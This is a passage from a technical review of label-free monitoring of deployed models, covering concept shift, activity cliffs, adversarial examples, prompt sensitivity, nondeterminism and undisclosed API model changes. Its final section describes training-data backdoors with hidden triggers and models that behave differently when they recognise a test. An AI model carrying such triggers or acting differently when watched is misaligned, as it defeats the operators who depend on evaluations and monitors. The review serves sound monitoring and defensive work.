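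Retraining may not require many labels either. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), most methods for choosing samples nearly matched the results of full labelling with labels for only 10% of new files. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) allowed labels for 0.1% of network traffic in each period. Even with random sampling, a classifier that identifies connected devices kept an average F1 score of about 0.90.

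### Obstacles in practice

Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views at three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said they lacked good labelled data, baselines, and thresholds for deciding when to act. Without a baseline, an operator can't measure a loss in performance, let alone split it by cause. In large systems, logs are also spread across many machines, which makes it hard to assemble the records that Leest and colleagues use to identify faults. Customers of an outside supplier often can't see what data or components its model uses.

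Participants also mentioned organisational obstacles: the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff, and waits of several months for permission to run studies involving people. They disagreed or were unsure about who should fix a problem once found. The NIST document records these opinions but does not measure how common each obstacle is, and it focuses on generative AI.

Research offers limited help with these problems. In their review, Naveed and colleagues found that studies often overlook the challenges practitioners face, and that few automated monitoring tools can be adapted to a particular system.

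## When similar inputs have different correct answers

In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of US adults with the condition from about 32% to 46%. A model that applied the old definition perfectly would now misclassify about 14% of US adults, even though their blood pressure had not changed.

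This was concept shift, and it broke the assumption that local error is stable. The assumption can also fail when the inputs leave out something that affects the answer, when a tiny difference between two inputs changes the answer, or when people disguise bad cases as good ones. In all these situations, the model may still process inputs exactly as it did before.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

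In two hypothetical worlds, scanner B supplies 40% of the hospital's images. In the old-standard world, the failure rate is 9.2%, as before. In the new-standard world, radiologists have adopted a new diagnostic standard under which the same answers are wrong on 35% of B's images instead of 20%, so the failure rate is 15.2%.

A label-free monitor calculates its estimate $\hat R$ from the old labelled cases, the new images and the classifier's outputs. All of these are identical in the two worlds, so the estimate is identical too. Its distances from the two true rates, in percentage points, must satisfy

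$$|\hat R - 9.2| + |\hat R - 15.2| \ge 15.2 - 9.2 = 6.$$

The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 3 points in one of the worlds. An estimate of 12.2% is off by exactly 3 points in both. The estimate of 9.2%, which every input statistic implies, is correct under the old standard and 6 points too low under the new one. If the monitor uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, the same inequality holds for its average errors. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the 6-point difference between the worlds doesn't depend on the number of images.

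The argument also applies to alarms. Suppose the hospital has accepted a 9.2% failure rate as normal and wants an alarm if the rate rises further. Any alarm in the old-standard world is then false. A monitor with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in that world has the same chance of raising an alarm in the new-standard world, so it detects the new standard no better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

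How wrong an estimate can be depends on what the operator assumes. If the error rate on B's images could be anywhere from 15% to 35%, the overall rate is between 7.2% and 15.2%, and the best estimate could be off by up to 4 points. If any label could have changed, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The Ben-David bound includes this uncertainty in the term $\lambda$.

The proof covers only monitors whose data are the same in both worlds. New labels and a memo announcing the new standard would both differ between the worlds. A hospital that records changes to its diagnostic guidelines could therefore detect this shift even when the most sensitive test on its images could not.

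### A test on tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests this limit on tabular foundation models. These models predict one column of a table, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, from the other columns. Developers train them on millions of synthetic tables. A user then supplies some labelled rows and new ones, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training.

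The researchers built a detector, CALD, that tries to make the model contradict itself. The operator sets aside a small group of labelled reference rows, called anchors, and takes a batch of 128 new rows. CALD then adjusts only the last part of the network in 50 short training steps. The training favours correct answers on the anchors and answers that differ from the original ones on the new rows.

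If the new rows resemble the anchors, changing the network's answers on those rows conflicts with fitting the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the network can change its answers on them without affecting the anchors, so the anchor loss falls further. CALD runs the same procedure on 50 batches of reference rows and raises an alarm when the new batch's anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the reference batches' losses.

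With these settings, the probability of a false alarm on an unchanged batch is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. However, this guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because the researchers chose each dataset's training step size using data they knew had shifted. With a fixed step size, detection was similar on average, and the false alarm rate stayed close to the limit.

They compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 shifts. Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, and seven were not. The table gives averages over the seven shifts of each kind. TabICL and TabPFN are tabular foundation models.

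| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |

CALD caught most harmful shifts and was far more selective than nearest-neighbour distance. But its advantage over the model's ordinary confidence was small, and on TabPFN it missed more harmful shifts than confidence did. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version that raises an alarm only if confidence has fallen too. On TabPFN, with a fixed step size, this reduced alarms on harmless shifts from 50% to 17%, and detection of harmful shifts only from 80% to 77%. This version would be less reliable with an overconfident model, whose confidence might not fall when its accuracy does.

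To test concept shift, the researchers left the rows of ten datasets as they were and systematically swapped their labels. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. They measured how well CALD detected the shift by AUROC, the probability that a shifted batch looks more suspicious than an unchanged one. On nine of the ten datasets, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. On the tenth, a forest cover dataset, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79. The researchers had sampled those rows by class, so swapping the labels slightly changed which rows they drew, and CALD detected that change.

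Changing the label frequencies gave an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of the ten datasets, because rows with different labels usually look different. AUROC was below 0.6 on bank marketing and diabetes readmissions, where rows with different labels look much alike.

The result for concept shift follows from the proof, so it mainly confirms that the experiment worked as intended. The experiment used one model and two random seeds, but more runs couldn't have changed the conclusion. Real concept shifts can be easier to notice than the one in the experiment, because whatever changes the labels often changes some inputs too. How often they do more damage than a change in the inputs has to be measured.

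### How often the relation changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues studied this question in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), using tables of US census data, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained models on data from one place or period, tested them on data from another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to break down the loss of accuracy. The table shows seven of their comparisons. The last column shows how well a straight line fitted across many models predicts accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old data, where 1 is a perfect fit.

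| Old data → new data | Prediction task | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from changed relation | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Moving home | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York → Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California → Oregon | Traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
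| 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly young → mostly older people | Income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the age shift themselves because they found few natural shifts in which a change in the inputs was the main cause of the drop in performance. In 87% of the 169 pairs where performance fell by more than 8 points, they attribute over half of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and labels. (Their introduction gives 80% for what seems to be the same count.) In these pairs, an estimate based on the new mix of inputs would have missed most of the drop.

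The poor fit of the lines also makes monitoring harder, because agreement-on-the-line would have little basis for estimating accuracy after a shift from California to Puerto Rico.

But the 87% counts only pairs with large losses, so it doesn't mean that most shifts are concept shifts. Most of the comparisons are also between places, whereas a monitor usually follows one system over time. In the comparison between 2010 and 2017, the changed relation caused only 13% of the loss. That is a single example, but it suggests that input monitoring may work better for a model that stays in one place than for one that moves to a new region.

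The choice of test data can also hide the problem. Researchers often test models by training them on the largest demographic group in a dataset and applying them to the smallest. Liu and colleagues found that in five popular tests of this kind, the transferred model did almost as well as the best model for the new group. Such tests therefore barely show whether a monitoring method can handle a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the study, again found that this was the most common kind of shift in its data. Training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

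### Variables that nobody recorded

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many of these changes. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts because of local economic conditions that the table doesn't contain. Let $u$ be such a missing variable. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\,P(u \mid x).$$

If $P(u \mid x)$ changes, the relation between $x$ and $y$ changes, even if the relation between $y$ and the full set of variables stays the same.

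Suppose a faint spot on an X-ray is cancer in 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, and the hospital doesn't record smoking. If 20% of patients with such a spot smoke, the cancer rate among all patients with the spot is 10%. If the share of smokers rises to 60%, the cancer rate rises to 20%. A classifier that always labels the spot harmless would then be wrong twice as often on images that look the same. If the hospital recorded smoking and the classifier used it as an input, this would be ordinary covariate shift, and the operator could correct for it with importance weights.

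For the move from California to Puerto Rico, the researchers found the largest changes among college graduates in business and education jobs. They didn't identify the missing variable, so their explanation is a conjecture, but it is plausible because Cai and colleagues' employment model lost accuracy in a similar way when they left out education.

A few new labels can still help when nobody knows the missing variable. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn census records into embeddings, trained small networks on them, and then updated each network with 32 labelled cases from the new state. For public health insurance, the update improved performance by 1.2 points on average over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs where the relation between inputs and answers changed most.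 The networks without the update also relied on labels from the new state, because the researchers used 32 labelled cases to choose their settings.

Liu and colleagues expect missing variables to matter less for photographs and text, which people usually label by looking at the input itself. This is reasonable for a photograph of a cat, but less convincing for an X-ray whose label comes from a later biopsy.

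### Activity cliffs

*Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) measured how much activity cliffs harm predictions. It defined a cliff as a pair of molecules that are more than 90% similar but differ at least tenfold in potency. The similarity could be in the molecules' fragments, their central scaffolds, or their text codes. The paper tested 24 methods on more than 35,000 molecules and 30 biological targets, mostly proteins that drugs act on. It split the data so that the test molecules had similar molecules in the training set.

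The researchers later found a software bug that had mislabelled some of the pairs. In the corrected results (van Tilborg and colleagues, 2023), the share of molecules that belonged to at least one cliff ranged from 9% to 54% across targets. The typical error on these molecules ranged from 0.58 to 1.74 log units, depending on the method and target. An error of 1.74 log units means the predicted potency is off by a factor of 55. Neural networks that learned directly from the molecules' structure generally did worse than simpler methods using fingerprints.

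The average effect was smaller than in these extreme cases. For the method that did best on average, a support vector machine using fingerprints, the error on cliff molecules was only 0.08 log units higher than the error on all test molecules, though the gap reached 0.32 on one target. The average gap is small partly because the overall error includes the cliff molecules. If cliff molecules make up 40% of the test set, and the error is 0.78 on them and 0.70 overall, the error on the remaining molecules is about 0.64, which is 0.14 lower than on the cliff molecules.

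The benchmark also excludes an extreme kind of cliff, in which two stereoisomers differ in potency. Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common fingerprints it tested give all such pairs a distance of zero. A model that uses only one of these fingerprints cannot tell the two molecules apart, because its input omits their spatial arrangement. Van Tilborg and colleagues removed molecules with different codes but identical fingerprints, about 10% on average, because the public records of spatial arrangement may be inconsistent.

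For other pairs, the steepness of a cliff is

$$\frac{|y - y'|}{d(x,x')},$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the potencies in log units. This ratio plays the same role for the labels as $L$ does for the local error in the smoothness assumption. If two molecules are 0.05 apart and differ by 1.5 log units, the ratio is 30, so even a very small distance allows a large difference in potency.

The number of cliffs depends on the representation, because the ratio includes the distance between inputs, which changes with the representation. In one dataset of 1,924 molecules tested against a coronavirus enzyme, Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues counted 142 cliffs with one fingerprint and 7,903 with another, both at 90% similarity. This comparison exaggerates the difference because 90% similarity is much harder to reach on some scales than on others.

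Comparing the same share of closest pairs in each representation is fairer. The researchers fitted a curve for this, and the Morgan fingerprint with Tanimoto distance did best. By that curve, the closest 1% of pairs were still about half as likely as random pairs to differ more than tenfold in potency. For molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor, they were almost 90% as likely, and only roughly the closest 0.1% of pairs were much less likely than random pairs to differ that much. A chemist with a labelled neighbour in the closest 1% may therefore learn less from it than its similarity suggests.

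In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that prediction errors for quantum-chemical properties were at least 15% higher in cliff-heavy regions than in smooth ones. They argue that the test molecules were well supported by similar training molecules, but the median similarity between a test molecule and its nearest training molecule was below 0.6. Even in their most severe group, the pairs had an average similarity of about 0.11. The result is therefore better evidence about errors in irregular regions than about errors on nearly identical molecules.

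Training a network to keep cliff pairs apart has not solved the problem. An ordinary network tends to give similar molecules similar embeddings, and *GraphCliff* (2025), a model designed for cliffs, still placed some cliff pairs close together. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, trained networks to separate the embeddings of molecules with different potencies. The embeddings separated by potency on the one target where they examined this, but potency predictions did not clearly improve across the 30 targets.

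Operators can still try to predict where cliffs are likely. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) used 25 million pairs of molecules to predict where on a molecule a small change would have an unusually large effect. The model ranked the right position first 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Predicting which change to make there was much harder, and on new scaffolds the predicted ranking of changes was worse than having no ranking.

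Estimates based on the model's errors on neighbouring molecules have a similar limit. Large errors on those neighbours are a reason to test the new molecule in the laboratory, but they can't show whether its potency will be higher or lower. The estimates also give no warning of a cliff if all the labelled neighbours are on the same side of it.

### People who imitate accepted cases

Attackers can adapt to a detector by making harmful inputs resemble normal ones. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a detector that watches the requests a program makes to the operating system. It compares short sequences of requests with those recorded during normal use. The researchers modified a known attack on a file server by inserting requests that had no effect, so that its short sequences matched normal ones. The modified attack could still do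 its damage without triggering an alarm.

Imitation is especially harmful to similarity monitoring because it raises the error rate among the inputs that look safest. Suppose a bank accepts 10,000 payments that closely resemble ordinary ones, and 10 of them are fraudulent. Fraudsters then learn to imitate ordinary payments and add 190 more fraudulent ones to this group. The share of fraud in the group rises from 0.1% to 2%, nearly twentyfold, while the number of payments grows by only 1.9%. A test on the inputs would probably miss such a small change, and the payments would still look safe when compared with their old labelled neighbours.

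Better embeddings help only if they capture something that is hard to imitate. A fraudster can easily choose an ordinary amount and time of day, but may find it harder to reproduce a customer's long history with a shop. The bank can also check a few randomly chosen payments, including ones that look safe, because fraudsters can't avoid these checks by making their payments look more ordinary.

### Images whose classes lie far apart

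The evidence on photographs is more encouraging. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four common collections. They call a dataset $r$-separated if

$$d(x,x') \ge 2r \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } x' \text{ belong to different classes}.$$

The distance between two images can be measured as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the smallest distance between images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 training photographs was about 0.21. Researchers who test whether small alterations can mislead a classifier usually change each pixel value by at most 0.031, about a seventh of that distance.

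The researchers prove that, for separated data, a classifier can be accurate on every image and give the same answer after any alteration smaller than $r$. If such an alteration makes a classifier of these photographs fail, the cause is therefore the model or its training, not the labels.

A new image within 0.21 of a labelled one would very probably belong to the same class. But two independently taken photographs normally differ by more than 0.21 in at least one pixel, so most new images have no labelled neighbour that close. Beyond that distance, separation doesn't guarantee that two images share a class, so the finding doesn't show that an operator can rely on the nearest labelled photograph.

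The finding also applies only to the distance the researchers measured, since feature collapse can close the gaps between classes in an embedding. The datasets consist of images that people sorted into distinct classes, such as cats and trucks, so wide gaps are less surprising there than they would be between X-rays of healthy lungs and X-rays of early disease. Even where the gaps are wide, redefining the classes can change the labels while the images stay the same.

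Operators can run a similar check on their own data by finding the closest pairs of reference cases with different labels in their monitoring embedding. If the hospital's new X-rays typically lie 0.5 from their nearest labelled case, but some healthy and sick reference cases are only 0.1 apart, a new X-ray in that region may have a different diagnosis from its nearest neighbour.

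## When a model treats similar inputs differently

A classifier can label one X-ray of healthy lungs correctly and mislabel a nearly identical one. Because the correct label is the same for both, the error comes from a small difference between the images or from something outside them, not from a new diagnostic standard or an unrecorded fact about the patient. Language models can also give inconsistent answers when a user rewords a question, asks it twice, or asks it again after the supplier has replaced the model. In all these cases, an earlier correct answer is weaker evidence than it appears that the model will handle a similar input correctly.

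### How far a small change can move an output

Suppose a classifier computes a score $s(x)$ and answers "sick" when the score is positive and "healthy" when it is negative. The Lipschitz constant of the score is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L \cdot d(x,x')$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the most that the score can change per unit of distance. An image with score $s(x)$ therefore gets the same answer as every image closer than $|s(x)|/L$. With a score of −3 and $L = 10$, that radius is 0.3.

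The radius can be tiny because small changes to many inputs add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model, whose score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Take 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small image, with an average absolute weight of 0.1. Someone who knows the weights adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each input with a negative weight. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is

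$$\sum_i 0.01\,|w_i| = 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 10.$$

If distance means the largest change in any single input, $L$ is 10/0.01 = 1,000. An image with a score of −3 is then safe only from changes below 0.003. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

Most small changes affect the score far less. If the signs of the 10,000 changes are random and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1. A large Lipschitz constant therefore removes the guarantee, but the model may still give stable answers on ordinary inputs.

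The constant also depends on the distance measure. For straight-line distance, it is the length of the weight vector, which is 10 here. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change can flip a linear classifier's answer if the score is small compared with that length.

### Alterations designed to mislead

Neural networks are linear enough for a similar attack to work on them. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the model's error:

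$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss that training minimises and $y$ is the correct label. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, people could still read handwritten digits altered in this way, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on such digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered digits left it between 86% and 90%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel. These were small networks from 2014, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and don't measure how vulnerable current models are.

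An invisible change to a photograph can alter an image classifier's answer. In one example, a change about as large as the smallest brightness step was enough to alter the answer of the classifier GoogLeNet.

An attacker can alter a correctly classified reference image and keep the result very close to the original in pixel distance, so its nearest neighbour would be falsely reassuring. Measuring distance in a late layer's embedding is hardly safer, because the network computes its answer from that embedding. The altered image therefore probably lies among images of the wrong class, with neighbours that support the wrong answer.

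A perturbation test has a better chance of detecting adversarial inputs. The operator runs the classifier on slightly rotated or brightened copies of an image and checks whether the labels agree. These changes often undo an adversarial alteration, which makes the labels disagree, but an attacker can design an alteration that survives them. For example, researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

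### The same request in different words

Users often reword their requests to language models without meaning to mislead. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of how rewording affects models. In one, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. This was the largest gap found, so a typical change of format has a smaller effect. In another, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, rewording changed how the models ranked against each other.

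Embedding similarity gives little warning that a model will treat two similar inputs differently. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions for language models that grade other models' answers. The versions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, well above the 0.80 that researchers often treat as high, yet the resulting grades agreed poorly.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain this with an argument like the one for the linear model. If $h$ is the model's internal representation of a prompt and $p$ is the probability it gives to a particular next word, then for small changes

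$$|\log p(x') - \log p(x)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log p\| \cdot \|h(x') - h(x)\|.$$

In one study, language models spread prompts with the same meaning far apart internally, which makes the limit on how much their outputs can differ very high. A high limit allows large differences but doesn't guarantee them. Still, the limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a question turns a right answer into a wrong one. They took 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with six published rewrites of each. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, which left 399 for Qwen3-32B and 428 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) and Gemma on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

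Their description of the test set doesn't explain how they chose the 500 questions, so the rates may not hold for MMLU as a whole. They also counted only changes from right to wrong. If Qwen correctly answered a quarter of the rewrites of questions it had originally missed, its accuracy would fall only from 79.8% to 78.4%, even though 8% of its correct answers had become wrong.

Some of the rewrites may not have preserved the meaning. When the researchers had an AI system screen 600 rewrites, it rejected all of those of three types and many of a fourth. But Qwen still failed on 19 of the 221 rewrites that passed (8.6%), so the doubtful ones don't seem to explain the result. The type of question affects the failure rate more. On ReClor, a test of logical reading with its own set of rewrites, each model failed on only about 2%.

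The model's own probabilities predicted failures better than distance did. Failures were more common when the original answer had only a small lead over the runner-up, as expected from the radius $|s(x)|/L$. This lead alone ranked failures with an AUC of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.79 for Gemma, and an operator with access to the probabilities can compute it without labels. To test distance, Hu and colleagues used pairs of rewrites of the same question, where Qwen failed on one and succeeded on the other. Inside the network, the failed rewrite was farther from the original in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

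An operator can also ask the same question in several wordings and compare the answers. If they disagree, the original answer is fragile, though it may still be right. For 93 of Qwen's 399 questions (23%), the original answer was right but at least one of six rewrites led to an error. A list of risky phrasings would be less useful, because whether a phrasing causes an error can depend on the order of the answer options. In a later test on ReClor, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused an error did so in only one of four orders.

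Rewording doesn't always have a measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 questions about whether to deal first with a living being or an object. Screened paraphrases produced no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the living being first. But this result compares overall rates, so individual answers may have changed in both directions.

Damaged text is easier to notice than a fluent rewrite. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts for five language models by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's first block of layers. Before the model generated any text, the classifier predicted which damaged prompts would fail, with an average AUC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught about a quarter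 of the failures. However, the most severe damage replaced or deleted every word in the affected passage. Even a person could only guess the answers to some of those questions, so some of the failures come from missing information rather than instability.

### The same request, run again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a score $z_i$ and draws token $i$ with probability

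$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always chooses the token with the highest score, so identical requests should get identical answers.

Deployed models often give different outputs for the same input. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order varies because servers process requests in batches, and the software may arrange its calculations differently depending on the batch size. The output for one user's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

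Rounding matters most when the top tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied considerably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the chosen token changes only if the variation exceeds the gap between the top two. A changed token, such as "that" instead of "the", may not make an answer wrong, but it can alter everything after it, and a change is more likely in a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier tests in which accuracy at temperature zero fluctuated by double-digit percentages between runs.

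Agents have more chances to go wrong because they carry out tasks in many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They measured consistency as the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, one with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04.

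Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. The measure also slightly overstates consistency, because a task at which a model succeeds exactly half the time should score 0 but scores 0.2 on average with only five runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

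Repeated runs can detect variation in a model's answers to the same input, but comparing inputs can't, because the inputs are identical. Suppose one system always fails on a fifth of its requests and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance of failing on each request. Both have a failure rate of 20%, and similar past cases would give the same estimate for both. If the operator runs every request twice, the first system repeats its answers, while the second gives one right and one wrong answer in 32% of cases. For questions with two possible answers, a majority vote over three independent runs would lower the second system's failure rate to about 10% but leave the first system's at 20%.

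### Text that the monitor doesn't record

A language model's input usually contains more than the user's message. The operator or supplier may add a system prompt (standing instructions), descriptions of tools, and documents retrieved from a database. If a monitor records only the user's message, changes to the other parts can alter the failure rate while the recorded inputs stay the same, as with the patients' unrecorded smoking in the X-ray example.

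Suppose a shop's chatbot retrieves the right page of the returns policy for 95% of questions. Its answers are wrong 2% of the time when it has the right page and 60% of the time when it has the wrong one, so its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. If reorganising the database lowers the share of right pages to 70%, the failure rate rises to 19.4%, even though customers ask the same questions.

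Liu and Chu found that the template around a user's question generally influenced the model's output scores more than the question did. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents that year in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

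When Rabanser and colleagues renamed tool parameters, reordered fields or changed date formats, most agents performed almost as well as before. Rewording the task instructions lowered some agents' performance much more.

An operator who assembles the prompt can solve most of this problem by recording the whole prompt. The change in the chatbot's database then shows up as ordinary covariate shift, and the operator can find any edit to the system prompt by comparing the current version with a stored copy. A customer who buys access to a supplier's model can't record what the supplier adds. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), suppliers apply default system prompts and sampling settings that they don't document, so the customer has to look for changes in the outputs.

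### Updates without notice

A supplier can also replace the model itself. To detect this, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 language-model endpoints (addresses at which a supplier offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They requested one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary a little from run to run, so the researchers compared averages over successive windows of 24 requests. They counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

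They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year, which would give an average endpoint about a 35% chance of changing within six months. Rates differed between suppliers, with 9 changes across Fireworks's 14 endpoints and none across OpenAI's 19. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable.

Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. The researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, or a harmful change from a harmless one.

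It also requires log probabilities, which were available from only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for language models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the output text. To detect changes, the method searches for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other at temperature zero. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

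If the two tokens are equally likely, three requests all return the same token a quarter of the time, even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore averaged over several prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found such changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the supplier had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

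Faults that affect only some requests are harder to detect. The same paper describes bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such a fault occurs at random, three test requests would all miss it 59% of the time. *API-TAIL* addresses a similar problem, in which a supplier secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. It first adjusts for settings that affect all responses, then counts the individual responses that remain very unlikely for the advertised model. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in set situations with those a trusted copy chooses. It told apart all 630 pairs of models in its tests.

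As with GPT-4's repeated radiology exam, comparing inputs wouldn't reveal such an update. Once a version check flags one, though, the fix is easier than after concept shift because the old labels are still correct. The operator can run the stored reference cases through the current model and measure its local errors again. Someone has to grade the new outputs if they are free-form answers, but the operator doesn't have to wait for new outcomes.

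### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Chauvin and colleagues note that a supplier could recognise their test prompt and keep answering it as before while changing everything else. Similarly, a model that nobody has updated can behave differently depending on a cue in the input.

In a backdoor attack, someone plants documents in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this attack on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers did not establish whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that commercial models receive.

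Earlier cases provide very little information about a trigger, a few words that cause the model to fail when they appear in a prompt. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 prompts and always causes a failure, while the model fails on 1% of other prompts. There is about a 90% chance that none of 1,000 reference cases contains the trigger. Adding a few words hardly changes the embedding of a long prompt, so a prompt with the trigger has many close neighbours, and the failure rate estimated from them is about 1%.

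A monitor that searches for unusual strings might detect the trigger, but only if the attacker has chosen a phrase that users rarely write. If the trigger makes the model produce gibberish, output monitoring would catch it immediately. A trigger that makes a coding assistant insert a subtle security flaw would be harder to catch, because someone has to check the code. Operators can also delete parts of a suspicious prompt and run it again. If removing three irrelevant words changes the output completely, those words are worth investigating.

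A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes a more general problem, because the cue that identifies a test can be present in all the reference cases and absent from deployment. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1% of tests but in 10% of real use. If the embedding doesn't capture the cue, test prompts and live prompts look alike, and the operator predicts a 1% failure rate in real use. If the embedding does capture it, the live prompts look unfamiliar, which at least warns the operator. Importance weighting still can't correct the estimate because, as with scanner C, the reference data contain no comparable cases.

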